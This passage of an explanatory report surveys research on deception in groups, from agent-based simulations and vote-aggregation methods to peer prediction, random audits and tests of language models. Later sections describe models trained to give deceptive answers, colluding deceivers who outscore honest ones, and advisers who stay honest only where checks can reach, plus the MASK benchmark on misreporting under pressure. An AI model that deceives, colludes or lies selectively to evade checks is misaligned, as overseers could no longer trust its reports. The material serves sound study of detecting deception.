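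Suppose the new drug works for 60% of patients. Each success then multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If a scientist who is 60% sure of the new drug sees four successes and six failures, her confidence drops to 40% and she stops testing it. About one trial in six gives a result at least this bad. If everyone shares results with everyone else, an unlucky start can make the whole community give up on the better drug. Kevin Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that communities with fewer connections could be slower but more reliable, because some members kept testing while others were discouraged.

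With drug companies in mind, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a permanently biased agent in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015). The agent's results favour the worse option in every round, whatever the others find. Holman and Bruner concluded that one such agent prevents the community from ever converging on the truth, but this doesn't hold in every version of the model. In the example above, nine honest scientists who kept testing the new drug would usually outweigh a colleague whose results always showed a 40% success rate. But if the honest scientists lost confidence and stopped testing, all later evidence would come from the biased agent, which never stops.

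One remedy Holman and Bruner explored is to let agents choose whom to trust. This can isolate a biased agent once the honest agents have a good idea of the truth. But if agents trust those whose results agree with their own beliefs, a community whose early beliefs are mistaken may isolate an honest member instead. A single listener with a mistaken belief can come to distrust an honest source in the same way.

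In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled a propagandist who reports only genuine results. They based it on the tobacco industry, which publicised independent studies that suited it and selectively published research it had funded. Scientists in the model share results with one another, while policymakers do no research and learn from the propagandist and some of the scientists. Although the policymakers update their beliefs correctly on everything they hear, they can become convinced of the wrong answer even while the scientists reach the right one. The propagandist has λ = 0 in this report's terms, since every result it shares is true.

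The size of the studies matters a lot, because small studies more often give misleading results. Suppose a propagandist tests the new drug from the example and publishes a study only if more than half of the patients fail to improve. The last column of the table below shows how much research the propagandist must do, relative to the honest research that policymakers hear about, before the evidence that reaches policymakers points the wrong way on average.

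| Patients in each study | Chance that a study makes the better drug look worse | Research the propagandist needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Half as much |
| 10 | 17% | About 4 times as much |
| 100 | Under 2% | More than 200 times as much |

Policymakers could therefore protect themselves by disregarding small studies, or by requiring researchers to register every study before starting it. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair by giving equal space to results on each side can mislead policymakers even without a propagandist.

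### Tracking who is honest

*A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) describes a simulation called Laputa in which agents learn how far to trust one another. Laputa applies the model of a single source's reliability described earlier to a whole network. Each agent has a degree of belief in a yes-or-no claim, can investigate the claim with some accuracy, and hears from other agents through one-way links.

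In a sample run with characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is 52% sure of a claim when his brother Mycroft tells him it is false. Holmes thinks there is only a 19% chance that what Mycroft says is true, so the denial makes him 82% sure of the claim.

Olsson compared communities of truth-tellers with communities of liars. A truth-teller asserts a claim when more than 90% sure of it, and a liar asserts it when less than 10% sure. Agents' own investigations were right about 75% of the time, and agents initially trusted one another to a similar degree. After 100 steps, the average degree of belief in the truth had risen by 0.29 among truth-tellers and 0.10 among liars, out of a possible 0.5. Olsson attributes the rise among liars to listeners learning to distrust them and believe the opposite of what they say. He notes that lies would be less informative if the question had more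 than two answers.

The result doesn't show that lying is harmless. The score compares agents' final beliefs with their starting beliefs, and agents also investigate for themselves. Olsson reports no score for agents who investigate but never speak, so the liars may have left one another worse off than if they had all stayed silent. These liars are also unusually easy to learn from because they lie in every assertion, unlike the minister's four liars, who lie only some of the time.

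*Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021) simulates agents who lie only some of the time. In its "reputation game", agents talk in pairs about how honest a group member is, and that member may be one of the two speakers. Each agent has a fixed probability λ of lying in any statement. All agents try to appear honest, and some also follow strategies, such as seeking out the most respected members or talking mainly about themselves.

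Listeners judge a message partly by the speaker's reputation and partly by how well it fits what they already think, so to make a lie believable, a liar guesses the listener's opinion and distorts it only slightly. Liars speak well of agents who have praised them and badly of those who have criticised them. Most agents "blush" in 10% of their lies, which reveals the lie to the listener. Agents who rarely lie are much harder to catch this way. A listener who hears 20 statements would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one blush if the speaker lies half the time, but only an 18% chance if the speaker lies a tenth of the time.

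Each agent keeps a running count of the statements it judges honest and dishonest from each member, but it cannot store how those judgements are connected. When two members accuse each other of lying, for example, an agent may have good reason to think that exactly one of them is honest, but it can store only a separate rating for each. This loss of information leaves the agents open to manipulation.

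Enßlin and colleagues found that manipulative, dominant and destructive strategies considerably raised an agent's reputation at the expense of others. They also saw echo chambers and group opinions that became fixed. Success here means a good reputation, so these results show how well a liar can do, and only indirectly how well the group judges. The agents judge only one another's honesty, not outside matters such as a dam.

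### Undoing false contributions

In all of these models, a false report has its effect as soon as others believe it. A group that keeps a shared written record can also remove false statements later. *Trolls, bans and reverts* (Lageard and Paternotte, 2018) simulates a single Wikipedia entry as a list of true and false statements that users add, check and delete. Honest users sometimes add errors but delete only statements they know to be false. Disinformers always add falsehoods and delete statements they recognise as true. Trolls also add falsehoods, but they delete everything they check and are more active than other users.

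When all users were honest, the entry became highly reliable even if most of them knew little. When half were disinformers, falsehoods accumulated. More frequent checking by honest users only slowed this, and making a fifth of all users highly reliable experts did not stop it. Trolls were more destructive than disinformers. When 25% of users were trolls, the entry never became reliable, and even 5% caused occasional mass deletions.

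Lageard and Paternotte then tested two defences. In the first, honest users report harmful edits to administrators, who can ban the person responsible. In the second, users can immediately restore an earlier version of the entry, which is much quicker than rewriting it.

| Defence | Effect on disinformers | Effect on trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Bans only | The entry becomes reliable | There are fewer trolls, but mass deletions continue |
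| Restoring earlier versions only | The entry still becomes unreliable | It works if trolls are below roughly 10% of users |
| Both | The entry becomes reliable | The entry becomes reliable |

The 10% figure depends on other settings, including how much a troll can change in one edit. It is unclear whether it applies when both defences are used together. Lageard and Paternotte apply it to that case in their discussion, but their main run with both defences succeeded even though half of the users were trolls at the start. The result for both defences together did not change when they varied how reliable users were, or when a small number of users made most of the edits.

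These bans work so well partly because administrators in the simulation never misjudge a reported edit, and ban a user only if the edit really was harmful. Honest users who make mistakes also get banned, but more slowly than disinformers. This suggests that part-time liars, which the simulation doesn't include, would be a problem. A disinformer who usually added true statements would look like an honest user who makes occasional mistakes, so administrators could not remove such disinformers quickly without also removing many honest users.

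### The shape of the network

If a few members have many more followers than the rest, a deceiver may need to fool only those few to mislead most of the group. Suppose 100 diners each follow one of five restaurant critics, and a bad restaurant fools one critic. The restaurant misleads 20 diners if each critic has 20 followers, but it misleads a majority if the fooled critic has 60.

In *How Robust Is the Wisdom of the Crowds?* (2015), Noga Alon, Michal Feldman, Omer Lev and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this problem by proving theorems and did not rely on simulation. In their model, an adversary chooses which members of a network are experts, and each expert passes on the truth with a probability above one half. The majority of the network will very probably be right if no member has too many connections. In random networks and others with no poorly connected parts, a similar guarantee holds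 even if the adversary also chooses which experts are wrong, as long as most experts are right. The wrong experts in the model are honestly mistaken, but lying experts would mislead the members who follow them in the same way.

Deception can also change the network. *Effects of Deception in Social Networks* (2014), by Gerardo Iñiguez, Rafael Barrio and colleagues, simulates people whose ties strengthen or weaken as they exchange opinions. Selfish lies fragmented the network, while white lies, told to keep relations smooth, helped hold it together. In *Dynamics of Deceptive Interactions in Social Networks* (2015), Barrio and colleagues let agents decide in each exchange whether to deceive, depending on their situation. Agents who lied in a larger proportion of their exchanges tended to connect communities with different opinions.

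That is a plausible picture of part-time lying, since someone who belongs to two groups that disagree has reasons to tell them different things. It would also put the least candid members where information passes between groups. But success in these models means a cohesive network, and the opinions are not right or wrong, so a community united by white lies could still be mistaken about a factual question, such as one about a dam.

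Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, asked which kind of honest agent does more to discourage deception. Each of their 900 agents is a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator. Investigators tell the truth and also use resources to check what others say. Agents tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. In the main simulations, a deceiver gains 0.10 from meeting a truth-teller, and an investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver. A truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator, who has used resources on an unnecessary check. In each case, the other agent loses the same amount.

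Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors, so the population tends to cycle among them. Song and colleagues then added artificial agents that never change strategy. The table shows the largest effect these agents had on the others, and the share of fixed agents at which it occurred.

| Network | Fixed truth-tellers: highest share of deceivers | Fixed investigators: highest share of truth-tellers |
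|---|---|---|
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 85%, with 13% fixed | 66%, with 29% fixed |
| Scale-free, with a few highly connected agents | 89%, with 2% fixed | 74%, with 1% fixed |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 70%, with 30% fixed | 80%, with 20% fixed |

Adding committed truth-tellers increased deception, while adding committed investigators increased truth-telling. This follows from the payoffs, because agents who always play one strategy help whichever strategy beats it. Extra truth-tellers give deceivers more victims and lower the payoff from investigating.

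Song and colleagues also conclude that adding more fixed agents eventually weakens the effect, but the evidence for this is less convincing, at least when everyone is connected. Under the model's payoffs, all the other agents do best by deceiving once fixed truth-tellers exceed 30% of the population, and by telling the truth once fixed investigators exceed 20%. At those thresholds, the other agents make up 70% and 80% of the population, the same as the reported peaks. Song and colleagues describe their figures as shares of the agents who are free to change. If the figures are really shares of the whole population, the later decline only means that fewer agents are left to change.

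The simulations also included a penalty for deceivers whom investigators catch, which did not stabilise truth-telling. But with the payoffs in the main simulations, the penalty formula reduces the deceiver's loss. At a setting of 0.4, the loss falls from 0.15 to 0.09. The test therefore provides little evidence about what real penalties would do. Investigators in the simulation also never make mistakes, and the simulation measures how many agents tell the truth, not whether anyone's beliefs are accurate.

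### How often the simulated deceivers lie

Few of these models vary the lying rate, and most of their deceivers never report candidly.

| Model | How often deceivers misreport | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence with campaigners | In every round | Truth-seekers' opinions close to the truth |
| Permanently biased scientist | Results biased in every round | The community settles on the better option |
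| Selective propagandist | Never, but leaves out unwelcome results | Policymakers believe in the better option |
| Laputa | In every assertion | A rise in average belief in the truth |
| Reputation game | At a rate fixed for each agent | A reputation for honesty |
| Wikipedia entry | In every contribution | A high share of true statements |
| Misled experts | Experts are wrong by mistake | The majority of the network is right |
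| Networks of social ties | In some exchanges | A cohesive network |
| Truth-tellers and investigators | Whenever it serves to mislead, until they switch strategy | A high share of truth-tellers |

Many agent-based models of communities with deceivers concern a single question, so they cannot represent an agent that lies about some questions and is honest about others. Douven and Hegselmann call this a serious limitation, because the same group might tell a blatant lie about one issue and a subtle one about another.

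A single-question model could still include campaigners who lie in some rounds and tell the truth in others. Where constant campaigning moves truth-seekers from 0.1 to 0.15, campaigners who told the truth in half of the rounds would move them to only 0.125 on average. The agents in that model don't remember who was right, so campaigners gain nothing by telling the truth in some rounds. None of the models in the table has all three features needed to study liars who build up trust and then exploit it: several questions, agents who remember one another's records, and a measure of whether the group answers correctly.

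### What the simulations establish

The main objection to these models is that their results may depend on arbitrary choices. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor re-examined Zollman's finding in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that fewer connections help only under a narrow range of conditions, when the better option is hard to recognise because the community is small, the studies are small or the two options are nearly equal. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020), Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some of the assumptions of a later model by Zollman and found that the effect of connections depended heavily on context. They argued that modellers must test a simple model extensively before they can say which real situations it describes.

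Some modellers reply that they are claiming less than critics suppose. Lageard and Paternotte say that they offer a possible explanation of Wikipedia's reliability, not a necessary or even a plausible one. Showing that something is possible can be enough to refute a general claim. The model of the selective propagandist, for example, provides a counterexample to the claim that people who reason correctly from true evidence are safe from propaganda. To predict how often propaganda succeeds, a modeller would need realistic figures for the size of studies and the number of independent scientists whom policymakers hear from.

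Douven and Hegselmann could not try every combination of values in their extended model, so they drew the truth, the campaigners' claim and the agents' habits at random. They did this 1,000 times for each of 36 combinations of campaigners and free riders, and published their code. They found no single piece of advice that protected truth-seekers in every case. Making agents more selective, for example, helped against subtle campaigners but sometimes let blatant ones win over free riders.

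Random testing does not establish what the agents represent. Douven and Hegselmann point out that the same equations could describe scientists who have found the truth and stick to it, among conspirators who gradually converge on a falsehood. The "campaigners" would then be the honest ones. The equations describe how a constant signal competes with a group drawn towards a different value, and the modeller decides which of the two to call a lie.

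Comparing the models with real behaviour could help researchers choose between them, but these papers do little of this. Lageard and Paternotte come closest. In their simulation, as on the real Wikipedia, there were sometimes edit wars, in which users repeatedly delete and restore the same material. The simulated edit wars were most common when disinformers were about as numerous as honest users and there were almost no trolls, and they became longer and more frequent when users checked earlier versions more often. Researchers could look for the same patterns in Wikipedia's public edit histories.

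## Can unreliable members be identified without an answer key?

In the Wikipedia simulation, bans worked because administrators always knew which edits were false. A minister with eleven advisers usually has only a record of who said what on each question. Statisticians and economists have developed several ways to estimate reliability from such a record, and each assumes something about how the members behave.

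### Weights for known accuracies

If the minister knows each adviser's report accuracy, r, and the reports are independent, the best rule is Shapley and Grofman's weighted vote, which gives each adviser a weight of log(r/(1 − r)). Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush also proved this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The weights come from Bayes' rule. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each adviser who says "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by r/(1 − r), and each who says "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into adding the weights of the "yes" reports and subtracting those of the "no" reports.

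An adviser who is right 20% of the time has a weight of log(1/4), the negative of the weight for one who is right 80% of the time. If the minister's four liars lied on every question, their accuracy would be 0.3, and reversing their votes would make the group as reliable as if everyone were candid. Because they lie on only half the questions, the minister can do no better than ignore them.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to questions with K possible answers, where the weight of a member with accuracy r becomes log((K − 1)r/(1 − r)). With four answers, a member's weight is negative only if its accuracy is below 25%.

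### Accuracy from agreement alone

Three members who answer many yes-or-no questions can reveal their accuracies by how often they agree. Assume that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, that each member is equally accurate in both cases, and that their errors are independent. Members 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

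Let d = 2r − 1, which is 0 for a member who answers by coin toss and 1 for a member who is always right. The formula then simplifies to 2a₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂.

Suppose that members 1 and 2 agree on 66% of questions, members 1 and 3 on 58%, and members 2 and 3 on 54%. Then

d₁d₂ = 0.32, d₁d₃ = 0.16 and d₂d₃ = 0.08.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ could be 0.8. In that case, d₂ = 0.4 and d₃ = 0.2, and the three members' accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

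But d₁ could also be −0.8. The other two values are then also negative, and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. These members would agree exactly as often as the first three, so no amount of data can separate the two cases. The minister has to add an assumption, for example that most members are right more often than wrong. If one answer is correct more often than the other, knowing how often each is correct can also help. If the minister knows that 80% of dams are sound, an adviser who calls 74% of them sound could have an accuracy of 0.9 but not 0.1.

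The method needs a lot of data when members are only slightly better than chance. After 100 questions, the measured agreement between members 2 and 3 would typically be off by about five percentage points, which is more than the gap between 54% and the 50% expected from coin tosses. After 10,000 questions, the estimate for member 1 would typically be within about 0.03 of the true value.

The method also fails badly if two members copy each other. Suppose member 1 is right 90% of the time, while members 2 and 3 always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Members 2 and 3 each agree with member 1 on 58% of questions and with each other on every question. The same calculation then estimates the accuracy of the two copiers at 100% and that of member 1 at 58%.

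Even when the method works, it estimates only r, so like an answer key it cannot separate lies from honest mistakes.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for groups of any size and questions with several possible answers. They were concerned with patient records, where the true response may be unavailable. The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the members:

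1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. For each member, work out how often they gave each answer when "yes" was provisionally correct and when "no" was. Also work out how common each correct answer is.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Return to step 2 and use the probabilities as fractional counts, so that a question with an 80% chance of "yes" counts as 0.8 of a "yes" question and 0.2 of a "no" question. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

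Toloka calls step 3 the expectation step (E-step) and step 2 the maximisation step (M-step) in the documentation for its crowdsourcing software. After each round, the observed reports are at least as probable under the new estimated rates as they were under the previous ones.

The table shows results for the three members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 over a very large number of questions. The results come from a simpler version of the algorithm, with one accuracy for each member.

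| Round | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Probability that member 1 is right when the other two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 51% |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 72% |

The first round overrates members 2 and 3 because each of them helps form the majority that serves as the answer key. By the sixth round, member 1 outweighs the other two together, and the group's reliability rises from 83%, the rate for a majority vote, to 90%. The estimates are still far from their final values at that point, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the procedure as "slow but sure".

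Starting from the majority assumes that most reports are right. If the true accuracies were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the algorithm would go through the same rounds and get most questions wrong.

The full version, with separate rates for "yes" and "no" questions, can detect a liar who always lies in the same direction. Suppose an informed adviser wants every dam to stay open, so he calls all sound dams safe and also 80% of failing ones. His "safe" is then very weak evidence, but his "unsafe" is decisive because he never says it about a sound dam. The algorithm can learn this from the other advisers' reports. It cannot represent an adviser who lies about dams but tells the truth about bridges, unless the minister runs it separately for each subject.

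### Tests on language models

Researchers have tried these methods on groups of language models that answer the same questions. Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI and SNLI), which of two hypotheses better explains a situation (AlphaNLI), and which of two AI responses is better (RewardBench). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

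| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Votes weighted by measured accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote on MNLI and only slightly better on AlphaNLI. Weights based on known answers hardly helped either. Kohli attributes this to correlated errors, and estimates that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached 94% on MNLI. Another reason is that the models were about equally accurate on MNLI, with error rates between 28% and 36%. The formula for three possible answers would give them weights ranging only from about 1.3 to 1.6, so weighting would seldom overturn a majority.

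Ai and colleagues had more success with a method that finds the accuracies that best fit the observed agreement rates, much as in the three-member calculation. With four fairly strong models, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences between AI responses, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases, which covered 16 combinations of models on each of three datasets. Some groups of weak models gained more than nine points. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong answer, accuracy rose only from 17% to 25%.

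*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that methods which assume independence can fail however many judges there are. In one example, judges answer at random when the correct answer is "no". When it is "yes", they tend to vote together, but are equally likely to favour either answer. Each judge is right exactly half the time, so the usual weights are all zero, yet a large majority for either answer shows that the correct answer is "yes". The same could happen with liars who coordinate only when they have something to hide.

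Balasubramanian and colleagues use such patterns by estimating how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, allowing that strength to vary with the correct answer. They report better results than the classical methods on three tasks with six language models.

All these tests used models that were trying to answer correctly, so they show how well the methods handle errors, including shared errors, but not how well they handle deliberate misreporting.

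### Guarantees against arbitrary raters

The methods described so far assume that unreliable members follow some statistical pattern. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, drop this assumption. In their model, many raters judge the quality of many items. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. A manager wants to pick out the best fraction β of the items and can rate a few items personally.

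The reliable raters broadly agree with one another, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If a fraction α of raters are reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large. When a fifth are reliable, for example, the manager has at most five groups to test against a few trusted ratings. Two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so the algorithm first estimates how each rater would have judged the remaining items. It also limits how many items count as endorsed by each rater, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top ratings to half the items.

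Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the best possible selection. The number of ratings required from each person doesn't grow with the number of raters, provided there are about as many items as raters. It is proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴) for each rater and roughly to 1/(βε²) for the manager. If the reliable share, α, falls by half, each rater has to rate eight times as many items, while the number the manager has to rate hardly changes.

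The manager's own ratings are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could copy the behaviour of the reliable ones exactly, but with the items shuffled, so that they praise bad items as consistently as the reliable raters praise good ones. The manager could not tell from their ratings alone which group was honest. The same problem arose with the two solutions of the three-member calculation, where a few trusted answers also solve it.

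In Steinhardt and colleagues' model, some raters who lie occasionally still count as reliable. The model allows raters who match the manager's judgement only 60% of the time, such as someone with p = 0.7 who lies on a random quarter of questions. A rater who lies about particular items does not qualify. One very bad item may be enough for a saboteur, and the selection can still include a few because the model guarantees only average quality.

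A group with few trusted answers has to decide how to use them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that panels of AI judges usually do better when trusted answers are used to adjust for every judge's errors than when they are used to select only the most accurate judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method, because errors shared by most judges call for a different method from errors concentrated in a small group. With more answers, a group can train a program to recognise which responses to trust. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, did this for three small models, using 3,200 questions for training and validation. On 800 other questions, the program beat the models' majority vote by 8.1 percentage points.

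### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can be wrong because most people share the same misleading evidence. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a remedy in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The group then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

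Suppose a dam is equally likely to be sound or failing. If it is sound, 90% of people have evidence that it will hold and 10% that it will fail. If it is failing, 60% have evidence that it will hold and 40% that it will fail. Most people therefore say it will hold in either case, so a majority vote never detects a failing dam.

By Bayes' rule, people with reassuring evidence expect 22% of answers to be "fail", and people with alarming evidence expect 34%. If the dam is failing, 40% say "fail", while the average prediction is about 27%. If it is sound, only 10% say "fail", while the average prediction is about 23%. "Fail" is therefore surprisingly popular only when it is correct. The method works because people with alarming evidence know that others may lack it, while people with reassuring evidence underestimate how many others have alarming evidence.

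Liars can defeat this method by misreporting their predictions. Suppose the dam is failing and a group of liars all answer "hold" but predict that everyone else will say "fail". They lower the number of "fail" answers and raise the number expected. If the others don't anticipate this, liars need to be only about 12% of the population to make "hold" the surprisingly popular answer. Using the median prediction instead of the average raises that threshold to about 17%.

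Prelec and colleagues assumed that people have no stake in the outcome. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* adapts the idea to voters who do. Voters answer questions about their preferences and predict other people's answers, and the rule for choosing the winner leaves no group able to gain by lying together. However, everyone must know what share of voters always favour each side and what share would change their minds with the facts. Without this knowledge, no voting scheme can reliably choose the winner and also prevent groups from gaining by lying.

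Ai and colleagues tested a version of the surprisingly popular method for language models that calculates the predictions from past agreement instead of asking for them. In a simulation with two possible answers and four agents whose accuracies ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a majority vote. They suggest that language models have less of the shared bias that the method corrects in people. The simulation can't test this explanation, because its agents err independently and so have no shared bias.

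Inverting the rule gave better results. The inverted rule compares each answer's votes with the number expected if the other agents had all answered differently. It was right 90% of the time in the simulation, but on UltraFeedback and MMLU it improved on majority voting by only about one point.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to make honesty worthwhile by scoring each member on how well their answer helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one member's answer before and after seeing another's. The member whose answer the expert sees is the source, and the member whose answer it predicts is the target. The source's score is

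log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Suppose the source's signal has an accuracy of 0.9 and the target's has an accuracy of 0.7, so their honest answers agree 66% of the time. Suppose also that the expert expects both to be honest. Using natural logarithms, the source scores log(0.66/0.5), or 0.28, when the answers agree and −0.39 when they disagree. The table gives the source's average score.

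| Source's answers | Target's answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.05 |
| Random | Honest | −0.05 |
| Always reversed | Honest | −0.16 |
| Always reversed | Always reversed | 0.05 |
| Always "yes" | Always "yes" | 0.28 |

If the target is honest, the source does best by being honest too. But two members who both reverse their answers score as well as two honest ones, and two who always say "yes" score far better, though their answers contain no information. Qiu and colleagues prove that no stable pattern of behaviour scores higher than honesty if everyone has the same prior expectations and the experts respond correctly. Experts who respond correctly would learn to expect "yes" every time, so the score for saying it would fall to zero, whereas an expert that didn't adapt would keep rewarding it.

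The score must also matter to the members. An adviser who has taken a bribe from a dam company can afford to lose a small payment offered for honesty. If a member is a language model, a developer can make the score matter by using it as the reward in training.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to give deceptive answers. Further training with peer-prediction scores restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. This worked better than rewarding answers that a judge with 7 billion parameters rated highly. In separate tests, judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert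 can't work out the answer and so depends more on the source, which makes a misleading source easier to detect.

The results vary widely with the choice of expert. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models involved, and the highest figure came from an expert larger than the copies. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on questions with known answers, so their method works best with a small answer key. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was strong across mathematical topics (0.80), near zero in the humanities (0.02) and negative in general knowledge (−0.56).

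Deceivers can also outscore honest members if there are enough of them. In a group of four, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored a single deceiver below the honest members, but when two or three members were deceptive, it scored the deceivers higher. A much smaller expert still scored honest members higher when half the group was deceptive, but its results were mixed with three deceivers. The proofs cover a member who deceives alone, not several who collude.

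In most of these experiments, researchers told the deceivers to lie on every question. In the example above, a source that reversed its answers on a random tenth of questions would still average 0.03, compared with 0.05 for an honest source. The expert would need over 2,000 questions to tell the two apart reliably.

### Honest when someone can check

Agreement rates and answer keys both measure a member's past accuracy, so they can make a group more vulnerable to a member who is honest on checkable questions and lies on a few others.

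Suppose an eleventh adviser, who knows every answer but lies on 2% of questions, joins ten candid advisers with p = 0.7. The eleventh is 98% accurate, so their optimal weight is 4.6 times that of a candid adviser.

| Rule | Reliability when the eleventh adviser is honest | Reliability when the eleventh adviser lies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 95.3% | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| Weighted vote | 99.8% | 38.3% | 98.6% |

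The weights are correct, and the group is right more often overall. But on the questions where the eleventh adviser lies, the weighted vote is wrong more often than a coin toss. If those questions include the dam, the minister would be better off with equal votes. Capping every adviser's weight would limit the damage but make the group somewhat less accurate on ordinary questions.

A minister with enough questions on the sensitive subject can estimate each adviser's reliability on that subject separately. The informed adviser agrees with a candid one on 70% of questions when honest and on 30% when lying. If the adviser lies about every dam, twenty questions about dams would usually be enough to detect the drop in agreement, even if nobody learned the answers. This requires the other advisers to be candid about dams. If most of them lie about dams too, the few honest ones will look like the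 liars. The minister also can't measure an agreement rate from a single question.

### What random checks can detect

The minister could also pick some questions at random and pay for an investigation of each. If an adviser who never makes mistakes lies on a fraction λ of questions, the chance that n checks catch at least one lie is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of catching a lie, n must be about 3/λ. The minister needs many more checks if the adviser also makes honest mistakes, because one false report then doesn't prove that the adviser lied. The minister has to know how often a candid person with the same knowledge would be wrong, and show that the adviser is wrong more often than that. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detecting the liar. In the last two columns, a candid adviser also has a 5% chance of being wrongly accused.

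| Lying rate λ | Adviser never mistaken | Adviser's beliefs right 90% of the time | Adviser's beliefs right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 13 | About 60 |
| 10% | 29 | About 200 | About 1,500 |
| 1% | 299 | About 16,000 | About 140,000 |

A clean record puts an upper limit on the lying rate but doesn't rule out lying. If 300 random checks of an adviser's 10,000 answers find nothing false, the minister can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are lies, but that could still mean almost 100 lies.

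If an adviser plans a single lie, the chance of detecting it equals the share of answers that the minister checks, so checking a tenth of them catches the lie only a tenth of the time. Such checks might still deter a liar who fears punishment. If an undetected lie gains the adviser G, a 10% chance of being caught makes lying unprofitable only if the penalty is more than 9G. The minister also has to check the answer before acting on it, or will identify the liar only after the dam has failed.

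Random checks still fail to catch an adviser who lies only on questions that nobody can check in time. The minister has to make it hard to tell which questions can be checked, for example by asking about dams that engineers have already inspected in secret. An adviser who lies about dams would then be caught at the rates in the table, unless the adviser knows which dams the engineers have inspected and tells the truth about those.

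## How often do AI systems misreport, and do they fail together?

When the advisers are AI systems, the minister can run checks that would be impossible with people, such as putting the same question to a hundred fresh copies of a system, none with access to the others' answers, or changing one sentence of the question to see whether the answer changes. Researchers use such methods to estimate how often language models misreport, but they must also work out what a model believed, which is harder.

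### Separating mistakes from misreports

An answer key cannot separate lies from honest mistakes, so testers need two answers about the same fact from the same model: one given when it has no apparent reason to lie, and one given when it does. *The MASK Benchmark* collects both, with each example covering a single fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" asks the model for something like a press statement or a grant proposal, in a situation where honesty conflicts with another goal. Separately, the testers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and follow up with two related questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. If they vary, the testers record no belief and don't count the example as a lie. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the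 answer given under pressure with the belief.

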